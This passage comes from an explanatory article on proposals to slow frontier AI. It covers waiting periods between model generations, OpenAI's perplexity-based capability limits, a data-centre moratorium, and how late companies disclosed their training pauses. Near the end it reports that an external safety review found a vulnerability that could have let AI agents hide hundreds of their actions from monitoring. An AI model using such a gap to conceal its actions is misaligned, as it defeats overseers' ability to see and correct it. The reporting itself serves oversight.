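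He comes closest to the employees' subject when he raises a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. If a company needs b days to build each model with help from the previous one, and must wait w days before using that help, new generations arrive b + w days apart. A 90-day wait would lengthen the gap from 120 to 210 days if b is 120, and quadruple it from 30 to 120 days if automation cut b to 30. However fast the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six.

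The wait would slow a company by less than this, because its staff could keep working with the previous model. The rule would also need to define a new model. A company that updated one model with RL every week could argue that it never finished a new one, or a regulator could insist that the wait restarted with every update.

Critics told Common Dreams that the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Casar, a sponsor of the American bill to ban superintelligence, responded to the proposal by renewing his call for a ban. The waiting period allows each generation to be more capable than the last, with no upper limit. It is meant to give people time to examine a model before it helps build another.

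### OpenAI's limit based on prediction

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each set level. InfoCom reports that OpenAI favours basing these levels on perplexity, combined with other evaluations.

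Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 7 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. It is another way to express the loss that Kaplan and colleagues studied:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4. Ten times the training computation would lower the loss to about 1.78 and the perplexity to 5.9, according to Kaplan and colleagues' relation.

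Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it is a reasonable measure of pre-training, which teaches that skill, but a poor measure of most of the gains since 2024. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity can't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that values from different laboratories are hard to compare. A limit on perplexity alone would work much like a limit on pre-training, so the other evaluations would have to detect any capabilities added afterward.

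OpenAI published its own models' perplexity over time to help establish a common measure, but the values come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would slow a company only if it lacked the safeguards required for the next level. OpenAI suggests that the test for the first level focus on whether people can monitor the model.

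### A moratorium on new data centres

Some campaigners and politicians want to stop data centres from being built. Senator Bernie Sanders, the other sponsor of the American bill, called for a moratorium on new AI data centres in December 2025. This would limit the chips available for training and using models, but wouldn't forbid either activity.

The effect of a moratorium on new data centres would be gradual, because existing ones would keep running. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40% of top speed performs about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI trained Astra with more than 100,000 GPUs, which would stay in place. Unless the moratorium also covered upgrades, owners could replace old chips with faster ones until they ran out of power or cooling. Better methods would also let them get more from the same chips.

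Companies would decide for themselves how to divide a fixed supply of chips, and they might put their own research first. A company could serve fewer people and still complete its largest training run. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan when heavy use of Astra left it short of computing in September. That shortage was unrelated to a moratorium, but it shows that customers can be the first affected when computing is scarce.

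Safety work also needs chips. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computation being monitored. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of inference chips would lose about a sixth of its useful output if it began monitoring all its inference. Companies might accept that loss more easily while they can still add chips. A moratorium would make them choose between monitoring and output, unless a rule required monitoring.

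### What outsiders could check

Nearly everything known about the pauses comes from the companies that made them, and they often disclosed them late.

| What stopped | When the company disclosed it | When it ended | When the company disclosed the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-running model | 20 July | Several weeks earlier, for limited use | 20 July |
| OpenAI's RL on its latest models for deployment | 18 August | After two weeks | 18 August |
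| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | 18 August | 28 August | 1 September |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | 25 September | 1 October | 23 October |
| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | 30 November | Planned for January | |

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and the public knew about it for only the last six. OpenAI didn't disclose that the pause was over until 22 days after it ended. A rival that had slowed down in response could have kept its own work slowed for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

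Data from the outside wouldn't have helped much. MIRI's inspectors would measure the power and heat of data centres, but a company that stops RL can use the same chips to serve customers, so its power use may hardly change. Outsiders also can't easily confirm what a company would have done without a pause. Only Anthropic knows how firm its November date was, or whether the run would have been ready to start then.

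Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, described what OpenAI published in August as "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. She questioned how well a company's own precautions can work if no government checks them. OpenAI did name the activities it had stopped and the ones it hadn't, and it published a restart date for its largest run. But a company that chooses which activity to pause, how long to pause it and what "most capable" means can keep its promise without slowing down much.

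Evaluators with access to a company's internal systems can find out more. In a pilot review of OpenAI, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
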